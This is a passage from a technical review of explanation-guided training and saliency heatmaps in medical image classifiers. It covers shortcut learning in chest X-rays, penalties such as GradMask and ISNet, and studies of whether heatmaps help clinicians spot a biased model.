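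In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which indicate age but not pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant the explanations to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and expected clinicians to notice.

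Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. Accuracy was therefore higher with heatmaps by 1.5 points for the standard model and by 2.2 points for the biased models. If clinicians had recognised the bias, the second difference should have been much larger. Accuracy fell mostly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

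This is good evidence that a heatmap does not protect clinicians from a biased model, since assignment was random and the clues were unusually plain. But the study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average and were not radiologists. Three biased cases also give a clinician little chance to spot a pattern.

A study led by Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, had a more encouraging result. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's risk categories by one step. When the advice came before the radiologists' own judgement, they followed the wrong category in 36.1 percent of the altered cases without heatmaps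 and 17.8 percent with them.

The researchers changed the advice by hand rather than using a shortcut to produce the errors, so the heatmap presumably still reflected the network's original assessment, and its mismatch with the advice could have revealed the error. With a real shortcut, the heatmap and the wrong advice come from the same flawed assessment. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

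Other trials measured whether heatmaps improve accuracy in general. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, a further gain that was not significant. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Across the types of explanation in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

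In the most recent of these trials, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for skin images. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that explanations made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, while clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Seeing an explanation before forming their own view made users rely on the AI more. Xu and colleagues did not plant a shortcut either, but they found that people outperformed the AI on images with atypical features or unrelated artefacts. For such images, asking clinicians to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may be a better safeguard than a heatmap.

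## Site and view shortcuts in chest X-rays: heatmap quality against generalisation

Explanation-guided training is based on the assumption that a network whose heatmap moves onto the relevant anatomy also relies less on the rest of the image. The Graz group's penalty moved the heatmap into the brain, but the group never measured how much the predictions still depended on the scalp. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues examined heatmaps and generalisation together in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021). They built chest X-ray datasets in which the hospital or the camera view predicted the diagnosis, trained networks with several penalties, and tested them on images where the link was reversed. They initially expected better heatmaps and better generalisation to go together.

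### The penalties and the control

Two of the penalties act on the plain gradient of the network's output, also called the input gradient. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the first. For two classes with predicted probabilities p₀ and p₁, the penalty is

Σᵥ [∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂xᵥ]²,

where xᵥ is the brightness of pixel v and the sum covers the pixels outside the mask. Training multiplies this by a weight λ and adds it to the classification loss.

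Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, used the difference between the two class scores, y₀ and y₁, before the network turns them into probabilities:

√(Σᵥ [∂|y₀ − y₁|/∂xᵥ]²).

GradMask reported that penalising gradients outside the outline of a lesion raised test accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. With softmax probabilities p₀ and p₁ for the two classes, the gradient penalised in the older Right for the Right Reasons equals the GradMask gradient multiplied by p₀ − p₁, apart from its sign. The older penalty is therefore zero for any image where the two probabilities are equal, however much the network's scores depend on the background.

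Viviano and colleagues added a penalty of their own, activation difference, which needs a mask but no heatmap. For each image x they make a masked copy x′, which keeps the pixels inside the mask and randomly shuffles the others. The penalty is the distance between the network's activations for the two versions:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₂,

where h stands for the activations of a layer near the end of the network. If the network ignored everything outside the mask, the activations would be identical and the penalty zero. An adversarial variant trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, while the first learns to make that impossible.

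The control was a network trained in the ordinary way on the masked copies alone and tested on whole images. It received the same information from the mask as the other networks, but its training included no penalty.

To score each heatmap, the team kept as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contained. They then computed the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no overlap, and 0.5 means that two thirds of the highlighted pixels lie inside the mask. Random pixels score about 0.33 if the mask covers half the image but about 0.05 if it covers a tenth, so scores are comparable only within one task. The team scored input gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blanks out one cell of a 15-by-15 grid at a time and records how the model's output changes.

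### Counting crosses

In the first task, the network had to classify synthetic images by whether they contained one cross or two. In the 500 training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner whenever there was one cross and in the bottom right whenever there were two. These positions were reversed in the validation and test images.

An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had a test AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every negative image above every positive one. Activation difference and the adversarial method solved the task. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons kept the network from adopting the shortcut, but their training was unstable and they never reached full performance. Across training runs, higher overlap generally went with higher AUC, as the team had expected.

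The networks trained on masked images were an exception. They generalised well, yet their heatmaps still highlighted the box. They had never seen the box paired with a label, so they could not have learned what it predicted. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned from shapes inside the mask also respond to similar shapes elsewhere, and a box has straight edges like a cross.

### Enlarged hearts from two hospitals

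For the second task, the team combined X-rays from NIH with PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90 percent of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and the rest from NIH. The validation and test sets reversed these shares. There were equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and equal numbers from each hospital. A network that predicted from the hospital alone would therefore have an AUC of 0.9 on its training data and 0.1 at test.

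The average X-rays from the two hospitals differed in areas far from the lungs, such as around the shoulders, so the mask was a circle that hid the edges of every image. The team trained each method ten times on 5,542 images, then repeated this on data with no link between hospital and disease. The table gives mean results and lists overlap for input gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, in that order.

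| Training | AUC, link reversed at test | Overlap with the mask | AUC, no link in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.92 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.93 |

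GradMask and activation difference improved the heatmaps and slightly improved the AUC. Training on masked images gave the highest AUC, but its heatmaps were no better than those of ordinary training. Its results also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so its lead over GradMask may be due to chance. The link between hospital and disease had lowered the AUC of ordinary training by 23 points, and the best method recovered only seven of them.

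The poor result for Right for the Right Reasons is weak evidence about the method. The team chose each λ by a short automatic search, which selected the lowest permitted value, 0.0001, in both this task and the pneumonia task below. The penalty therefore probably had almost no effect in either task. Stronger penalties may have done even worse in the search, but the published test results do not show how the method would perform with an effective penalty.

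### Pneumonia and the camera view

The third task used X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. Some images were antero-posterior, with the beam passing from front to back, and others were postero-anterior, with the beam passing from back to front. In the 2,696 training images, 90 percent of the pneumonia cases came from one view, while most of those in the test images came from the other. A shortcut based on view could easily arise in a hospital, because technicians often use the antero-posterior view at the bedside for patients too ill to stand.

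| Training | AUC, link reversed at test | Overlap with the boxes | AUC, no link in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Masked images only | 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Activation difference | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.75 |

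The ordinary network did far worse than chance because it relied mostly on the X-ray view. Activation difference raised the AUC by 48 points, but heatmap overlap fell on all three measures. GradMask had the best overlap for input gradients and tied for the best for Integrated Gradients, yet its AUC was no better than chance. Viviano and colleagues treat this result as an example of good heatmaps without good generalisation.

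That is a fair verdict on GradMask's usefulness, but it understates how much the network changed. On a reversed test set, the AUC reflects both how much a network relies on the shortcut and how well it recognises the disease. The rise from 0.20 to 0.49 means that the view misled the network much less, so GradMask's better heatmaps did accompany a real reduction in reliance on the shortcut.

It is doubtful that the activation difference penalty itself produced the gain in AUC. An additional search that allowed much smaller weights selected a λ of about one trillionth for the same task, and the AUC was 0.71. A penalty that small should leave training practically unchanged, so the AUC should have stayed near 0.20. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the small boxes make even a tiny penalty powerful. A more likely cause is the learning rate, the size of each training step, which was almost 600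 times lower than in ordinary training. The networks also processed the masked copies during training, which may have altered the running averages in their normalisation layers. Whatever the cause, the networks generalised better without better heatmaps, so the comparison between heatmap quality and generalisation still holds.

### What the penalties cost without a shortcut

A hospital rarely knows whether its data contain a shortcut, so the last column of each table matters in practice. GradMask's AUC was within a point of ordinary training in both tasks. Activation difference lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts, where the runs varied enormously, and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. Giving it a negligible weight restored the AUC fully for enlarged hearts but raised it only to 0.61 for pneumonia.

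Training on masked images barely reduced performance when the mask was circular, but with the boxes the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. A network trained only on small patches of lung surrounded by shuffled pixels is poorly suited to classifying whole X-rays.

In the main experiments, the team tuned every method on validation images in which the link was already reversed, so they could choose settings that resisted the shortcut. Hospitals often lack such images. In a further experiment with five runs per method, the validation images had the same skew as the training images, and the team fixed λ at 1. For enlarged hearts, masked images still gave 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, against 0.64 for ordinary training. For pneumonia, every method scored below 0.5, with masked images best at 0.43 and GradMask level with ordinary training at 0.37. Viviano and colleagues recommend validating on images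 from a different environment, and point out that this doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

### The case against heatmaps as a diagnosis

Viviano and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are an unreliable way to tell whether a network has learned a shortcut, and that the cause of poor generalisation may not have a location in the image. Researchers often infer that if a network fails at a new hospital and its heatmaps highlight a shoulder, the shoulder caused the failure. If this reasoning were sound, networks with heatmaps on the relevant anatomy should generalise better. Viviano and colleagues plotted overlap against AUC for every training run with a shortcut. The two rose together for the crosses but showed no positive relation in either X-ray task.

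Overlap could mislead in both directions. Judging by overlap would have meant rejecting the masked-image networks, which performed best when the hospital changed. It would also have meant counting GradMask as an improvement on the data without a shortcut, where it raised the overlap for Integrated Gradients from 0.42 to 0.48 but barely changed the AUC.

The study's own tables also contain some evidence for heatmaps. Ordinary networks had a lower overlap when trained with a shortcut than without one in all six comparisons, across both tasks and all three kinds of heatmap. For enlarged hearts with Integrated Gradients, the overlap was 0.33 with the shortcut and 0.42 without it. The average heatmaps also showed more relevance on the shoulders when the hospital predicted the disease. Part of the difference may come from the test images, since the sick patients came from a different mix of hospitals.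 Still, heatmaps seem to respond to a shortcut when the training method stays the same, but to be misleading for comparing networks trained in different ways.

Viviano and colleagues concede that the penalties cannot stop a network from using spurious features inside the mask. They also acknowledge that the samples were small, the shifts between training and test data were extreme, and all the methods depended on masks. They ask for wider tests before anyone concludes that heatmaps and generalisation are unrelated.

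The masks also limit what the overlap can show. In the heart task, a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the lung scores as well as one that highlights the heart, because both areas lie inside the circular mask. A stricter mask might have revealed a relation between overlap and generalisation.

### If the mask helps without an explanation

The masked-image control uses the mask without adding a new outline to the organ, a comparison the Graz study lacked. With the hospital shortcut, it did at least as well as GradMask, and with the view shortcut, the difference between the two was within the variation between runs. This study therefore provides no evidence that penalising the heatmap reduced reliance on the shortcuts more than the mask alone could. The improvement came from an expert's knowledge of where to look, and a heatmap is only one way to pass that knowledge to the network. GradMask's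 advantage was that it reduced performance only slightly on data without a shortcut.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a gradient penalty acts only locally. It makes the output insensitive to small changes in the background of each training image, but the output can still change between those images. In a demonstration with two features, the boundary between the classes was correctly vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere. Forcing the whole function to be smooth fixed this, but they argue that so much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

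Their alternative alters the irrelevant pixels directly. For each training image, it searches for the change outside the relevant region that most increases the classification loss, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. They tested this on skin photographs in which a coloured patch appears only with harmless lesions. Worst group accuracy was 55.9 percent with ordinary training, 60.2 with a penalty on input gradients, 64.4 with the altered images and 67.5 with both. Replacing the worst-case change with random noise gave 55.2 percent, so the benefit of the mask depends on how the method uses it.

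The combined result is the best evidence here that a heatmap penalty adds something to the mask. The effect was larger on handwritten digits placed beside a decoy that filled half the image. Average accuracy there was 72.5 percent with the penalty alone, 67.6 percent with the alterations alone and 96.9 percent with both. Heo and colleagues explain that the worst change becomes difficult to find when many irrelevant pixels each reveal the label, and that the penalty helps suppress what the search misses.

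*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) tested networks on photographs of animals and objects with backgrounds taken from another class. Ordinary training gave 47.5 percent accuracy. A strong GradMask-style penalty moved the heatmaps onto the foreground but lowered accuracy to 45.9 percent. Adding training images with shuffled background pixels gave heatmaps about as good and raised accuracy to 53.3 percent. Across all the networks, heatmap quality explained about 40 percent of the variation in accuracy on these photographs but did not predict accuracy on ordinary ones. This only partly matches the X-ray result, because heatmap quality was related to accuracy when the background contradicted the label.

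*Where Not to Learn* (2026) includes the same kind of control. Its two comparison networks use the same object outlines as the main method, but only to alter the training images.

### Later chest X-ray studies

*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) shows that a penalty can change heatmaps a lot while changing classification little. Faruqui and Dubey used 15,000 X-rays from Hanoi with boxes for 14 abnormalities, and penalised the share of the strongest Grad-CAM relevance that fell outside the box for each abnormality. In one network, the share of all relevance inside the boxes rose from 14 to 62.5 percent. Mean average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks the images with each abnormality above the others, rose from 0.635 to 0.669. In three other networks, mean average precision rose in two and fell slightly in the third.

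Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once and tested it on images from the same collection as the training images, so the test could not reveal a shortcut. They do not treat the better overlap as direct evidence of what causes the predictions.

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*. They guided a transformer's attention, the weights by which it combines parts of an image, with both human annotation and self-supervised training. Their method classified and generalised better than two earlier forms of explanation-guided training. This challenges the pessimistic reading of Viviano and colleagues, but all the methods compared were explanation-guided, so we cannot tell from this comparison what the explanation adds to the annotation.

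In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps added little to error detection, and their relation to correct diagnoses differed between hospitals. For the same convolutional network, a heatmap concentrated on the chest modestly indicated that a positive finding was correct in Hanoi, but not at the training hospital. An error detector tuned at the training hospital became worse in Hanoi because it had learned a slight relation in the opposite direction. Keeping the half of the Hanoi findings with the most concentrated heatmaps cut false positives from 56.6 to 50.3 percent, whereas keeping the half in which the network was most confident cut them to 42.1 percent.

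### A clean heatmap with the shortcut still in use

The most direct evidence that a penalty can correct a model's heatmap without removing its reliance on a spurious feature comes from *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2023). They added a different text tag to knee X-rays for each of five grades of arthritis, then shuffled the tags at test time. They trained each version of the model five times. In an ordinary VGG-16 network, the quarter of pixels with the largest input gradients covered 66 percent of the tag. In a network trained with the Right for the Right Reasons penalty, they covered 2 percent.

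The penalised network still used the tag, although its heatmap indicated that it had stopped. Its average error rose from 0.275 grades with matching tags to 1.167 with shuffled ones, while a network trained on clean images had an error of 0.490 in both cases. In the penalised network's deeper layers, the strongest activations still covered the whole tag. This fits Heo and colleagues' argument, because an input gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in brightness, and swapping tags is a large change.

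On chest X-rays of children, the same penalty worked in two of three network types. Zhang and colleagues marked pneumonia with one tag and healthy lungs with another, then swapped the tags at test. They measured the F-score, which is 1 when a classifier misses no cases and raises no false alarms. The swap lowered it from 0.986 to 0.717 for an ordinary VGG-16, but only from 0.936 to 0.928 for a penalised one, and the tag disappeared from the penalised network's heatmap. In DenseNet-121, a deeper network, the penalty failed, and the F-score fell from 0.994 to 0.429. Tuning had set the penalty's weight to one ten-millionth for this network, and the heatmap looked the same as without a penalty. This failure therefore came from tuning or training, unlike the knee result, where the heatmap changed but the classifier's behaviour mostly did not.

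Zhang and colleagues' own method penalises activations at the tag's position in several layers and uses no heatmap. With this method, DenseNet-121 scored 0.941 with matching tags and 0.945 with swapped ones.

They also tried replacing the human masks with heatmaps from a small teacher network, which they trained on 1 percent of the X-rays, kept free of tags. Penalising activations at the pixels these heatmaps marked as least important to the teacher gave DenseNet-121 an F-score of 0.935 after the swap, compared with 0.302 when random pixels were penalised. The heatmaps helped reduce reliance on the tags, but only because the team already had some tag-free images. With the same approach, models trained on the knee X-rays still relied considerably on the tags.

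## COVID-19 chest X-rays: penalising relevance outside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups training networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays accidentally built a stronger link between image source and diagnosis into their data than the one Viviano and colleagues had created deliberately. Most large open collections of COVID-19 X-rays had few or no images of other patients from the same sources, according to *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The groups therefore took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and those of other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis.

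### How the shortcut came to light

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The COVID-19 cases came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers. The other cases came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. For comparison, the team assembled a second dataset from a single region around Valencia, Spain, with COVID-19 cases from several hospitals and the other cases from one hospital.

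A network trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the other dataset, so collecting all the images in one region had not solved the problem. The team ruled out two other explanations, because simpler models generalised no better and the gap remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

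To find out which image features the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with Expected Gradients. This method works like Integrated Gradients but compares each X-ray with many COVID-negative training images instead of a black image. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, which differed in style between the collections, and arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 repository. They also highlighted areas such as the image edges, the shoulders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

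The team also trained two image generators, one to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. They learned from the two collections without using the classifiers, so their changes show how the collections differ. The classifiers reliably predicted the new class for the altered images. The generators had therefore changed most of what the classifiers used, but this test can't show how much the classifiers relied on the lungs and how much on the markers.

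DeGrave and colleagues then edited X-rays by hand to test two of the suspected shortcuts. They swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the new marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and only four of the random patches raised them more. In the positive image, the swap divided the odds by almost 300, more than any random patch did. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

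These edits are direct evidence that the networks relied on the markers and on how the patient was positioned. But the figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how much these features mattered on average. The evidence that the networks relied on the diaphragm and the outline of the heart comes only from heatmaps.

The drop in performance had already shown that something was wrong, and the heatmaps helped the team decide what to test. The team got the idea about the shoulders by comparing heatmaps of positive and negative images. Without heatmaps, the markers and borders would have been easier to identify than the shoulders, because the team could also see these differences by averaging all the images in each collection.

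DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts. Patient positioning differed similarly between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the camera view in images from new sources. Some of the performance that the networks retained on the images from Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts. The team concludes that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. They did not try to correct the networks, but recommended better data collection and labels that grade disease severity.

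### A benchmark with better data

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten published types of network on 20,515 X-rays from a British national database covering 25 hospitals. The database included both COVID-19 patients and controls, so the two groups no longer came from separate collections. The best network had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out images from the database, 0.78 at a hospital trust in Leeds and 0.71 in Granada, Spain. Many of the original publications had reported AUCs above 0.90.

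For COVID-19 cases that this network classified correctly, Grad-CAM heatmaps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer heatmaps, made by backpropagating gradients, also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports and written annotations. Harkness and colleagues describe these as possible shortcuts, but they did not remove the devices to see whether the predictions changed. The experiments with planted tags and watermarks showed that heatmaps often highlight bright objects with sharp edges whether or not a network relies on them.

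They also retrained the three best networks on X-rays cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. Cropping made the networks slightly worse in Leeds and two of them slightly better in Granada. Harkness and colleagues suggest that performance fell in Leeds because cropping removed annotations the networks had been using. But cropping also made the best network worse at telling COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, raising its error rate from 40 to 51 percent. The heatmaps of the cropped images still highlighted medical devices.

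### How ISNet penalises the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, tried to make the network itself ignore everything outside the lungs. Their method, ISNet (implicit segmentation neural network), can train almost any type of image classifier. It needs an outline of the lungs for every training image, which a separate segmentation program drew in this study. Each training step has four parts:

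1. The network classifies a small batch of X-rays.
2. The program computes an LRP heatmap for every X-ray and every possible diagnosis. If the choices are healthy, pneumonia and COVID-19, each X-ray gets three heatmaps.
3. The program measures the relevance outside the lungs and adds it to the classification error: total loss = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heatmap loss. P lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the penalty.
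4. The program works out how each weight affects the total loss, including its effect on the heatmaps, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

After training, the network no longer needs masks or heatmaps. It takes a whole X-ray as input and has the same size and speed as an ordinary network of the same type.

The main part of the heatmap loss compares relevance in the background with relevance in the lungs. The program ignores the sign of the relevance and divides every value by the average inside the lungs. It then combines the values outside the lungs into a number, r, giving the strongest spots the most weight. With the usual settings, the penalty for one heatmap simplifies to ln(1 + r). This is zero if there is no relevance outside the lungs, and 0.69 if the combined background value equals the lung average. Because r is relative to the lung average, making the whole heatmap fainter doesn't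 reduce the penalty. A second part of the loss keeps the total relevance inside the lungs within a normal range, which stabilises training.

The method penalises the heatmaps for all the diagnoses because penalising only one would let the network use background cues to change the other scores. Suppose a marker appears only on COVID-19 images. A network penalised only for its COVID-19 heatmap could use the marker to lower the scores for pneumonia and healthy, leaving COVID-19 with the highest score. Preventing this requires a version of LRP that records negative contributions. In preliminary trials, Bassi and colleagues could not make networks resist background cues with LRP rules that leave out negative contributions. They give no figures, but this adds to the doubts about the Graz group's penalty, which used such a rule.

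### Changing the background and watching the output

To measure reliance, Bassi and colleagues added a small geometric shape linked to the diagnosis to the background of each training X-ray. They tested each network on X-rays with the matching shape, with no shape, and with a shape linked to a wrong diagnosis. The table gives the F-score averaged over the three diagnoses.

| Network | Matching shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
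|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (DenseNet-121) | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Lungs cut out first | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| Also trained to outline the lungs | 0.667 | 0.341 | 0.156 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Penalty on gradient × input | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Attention-gated network, no masks | 0.943 | 0.386 | 0.047 |
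| Vision transformer, no masks | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.327 |

This is evidence about the model itself, because the scores come from its predictions and only the shapes differed between the tests. ISNet's score did not change when the shapes disappeared or became misleading, while the ordinary network's fell sharply. The team repeated the experiment with photographs of dogs and of faces. Across all three tasks, the shapes did not affect ISNet or the method that isolates the lungs, dogs or faces before classifying the image, but they affected every other method tested.

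The network that learned to outline the lungs as a second task was also trained with lung masks, but it relied on the shapes as much as the ordinary network did. Information about where the lungs are was therefore not enough to remove this reliance, and in a network that sees the whole X-ray, the LRP penalty was responsible for removing it. But an explanation isn't necessary, because removing everything outside the lungs from the image also worked.

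Cutting out the lungs requires running a segmentation program on every new X-ray. ISNet was 70 to 108 percent faster than the two-network system and had almost 80 percent fewer parameters. Bassi and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on cut-out lungs could work without the segmentation program. On whole X-rays from outside hospitals, its F-score fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

Viviano and colleagues had more success training on masked images, perhaps because they shuffled the background pixels instead of erasing them. Bassi and colleagues did not compare ISNet with training on shuffled backgrounds, so their study does not show whether that approach would have matched it.

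The penalties may have performed differently because they used different types of heatmap. Bassi and colleagues argue that input gradients are too noisy in deep networks to guide training well, and that LRP suppresses much of this noise. Their results partly support this. On the dog photographs, with a 19-layer network, the penalty on gradient × input worked about as well as ISNet. On the X-rays, with a 121-layer network, the penalty's F-score dropped from 0.542 to 0.417 with misleading shapes.

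### Results at outside hospitals

Bassi and colleagues also trained the networks without planted shapes, on the kind of mixed dataset that DeGrave and colleagues had criticised, and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals and cities. They did the same for tuberculosis, taking all the tuberculosis cases in the training data from one collection and all the healthy people from another.

| Network | COVID-19: F-score | COVID-19: AUC | Tuberculosis: F-score | Tuberculosis: AUC |
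|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |
| Lungs cut out first | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.599 | 0.676 |

ISNet had the best results for both diseases. For tuberculosis, the ordinary network's F-score was above 0.985 on new images from the training sources, slightly higher than ISNet's 0.974, but at the outside hospitals it was 0.17 lower than ISNet's. This pattern would be expected if ISNet had avoided a shortcut that the ordinary network used.

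However, ignoring the background can't fully explain ISNet's lead, because it also far outperformed a network that received only the cut-out lungs. Bassi and colleagues suggest that cutting out the lungs encourages a network to learn from their outline, the same concern the Graz group raised about skull-stripping. Segmentation errors on unfamiliar X-rays might also have contributed. If either explanation is right, the heatmap penalty helps because it discourages use of the background without altering the image.

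Mixed image sources also weaken the external test for COVID-19, because the study lists separate collections for COVID-19 patients and for everyone else. ISNet mislabelled only 7 of the 1,665 people without COVID-19 as having it, although pneumonia and COVID-19 look similar on X-rays. It did much worse at recognising healthy people, labelling 157 of 370 as having pneumonia.

The best network in the British benchmark had an AUC of only 0.78 in Leeds, compared with ISNet's 0.952. The two tests aren't directly comparable, partly because the Leeds labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have no visible signs in their lungs. Even so, ISNet separated COVID-19 from the other groups almost perfectly, so it is reasonable to suspect that it was still using some difference between the collections. Swapping real markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would test whether that difference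 lay outside the lungs, but Bassi and colleagues edited only the planted shapes.

### Penalties that may change only the heatmap

The network still relied on the planted shapes after training with the Grad-CAM penalty. Grad-CAM takes its map from a late layer and assumes that each position there mainly reflects the same position in the image. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi warn in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (2024) that networks can easily learn to violate this assumption when training optimises the map. Information from a marker in the corner can then influence late-layer positions that correspond to the lungs, so the heatmap shows little relevance outside the lungs even though the marker still affects the diagnosis.

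This concern applies to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trains networks with class activation maps, the simpler relative of Grad-CAM. A second network learns to distinguish these heatmaps from real lung masks, and the classifier learns to produce heatmaps that the second network classifies as real masks. The study used a public collection of 21,165 X-rays labelled COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity or normal. Like ISNet, the method requires masks only during training.

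| Network | F-score, ordinary → guided | Heatmap outside the lungs | Predictions changed by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1 | 0.849 → 0.869 | 36.0% → 31.0% | 14.0% → 12.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.878 → 0.909 | 34.0% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 10.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.898 → 0.926 | 32.5% → 27.0% | 11.8% → 9.8% |

The gains were similar in six other published networks. Batchuluun and colleagues define framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings change but the evidence stays the same, which is close to a definition of reliance on the background. But they measure it as the share of the heatmap outside the lungs, which the training was designed to reduce. They describe a test that alters the background and leaves the lungs unchanged, but report no results from it. The rotation test does use predictions, but it rotates the lungs along with the rest of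 the image, so it doesn't isolate reliance on the background.

The higher F-scores show that guidance changed how the networks classified some images, as well as their heatmaps. But the gain may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because the training and test images came from the same collection. Batchuluun and colleagues also added rotated, flipped and blurred copies of X-rays before dividing the data, and they do not say that they kept copies of the same X-ray together. If some copies were split between the training and test sets, the scores would be too high both with and without guidance. They did not compare the guided networks with one that used the masks in another way. They acknowledge that they need outside data and that a heatmap focused on the lungs does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

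The hybrid method of Shu and colleagues, which guides a transformer's attention, raises a similar question. They trained it to recognise four findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, but not COVID-19. The training objective is

total loss = classification loss + α × mismatch with expert outlines + β × similarity between attention maps.

The last term, which needs no expert input, is the average similarity between the attention maps for different findings. It pushes the network to attend to a different region for each finding. The team trained on 3,025 X-rays, tested on 553 and averaged the results of five runs.

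| Training | AUC | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines only | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| Separate attention maps only | 89.3% | 67.6% |
| Both (the hybrid) | 89.3% | 69.4% |

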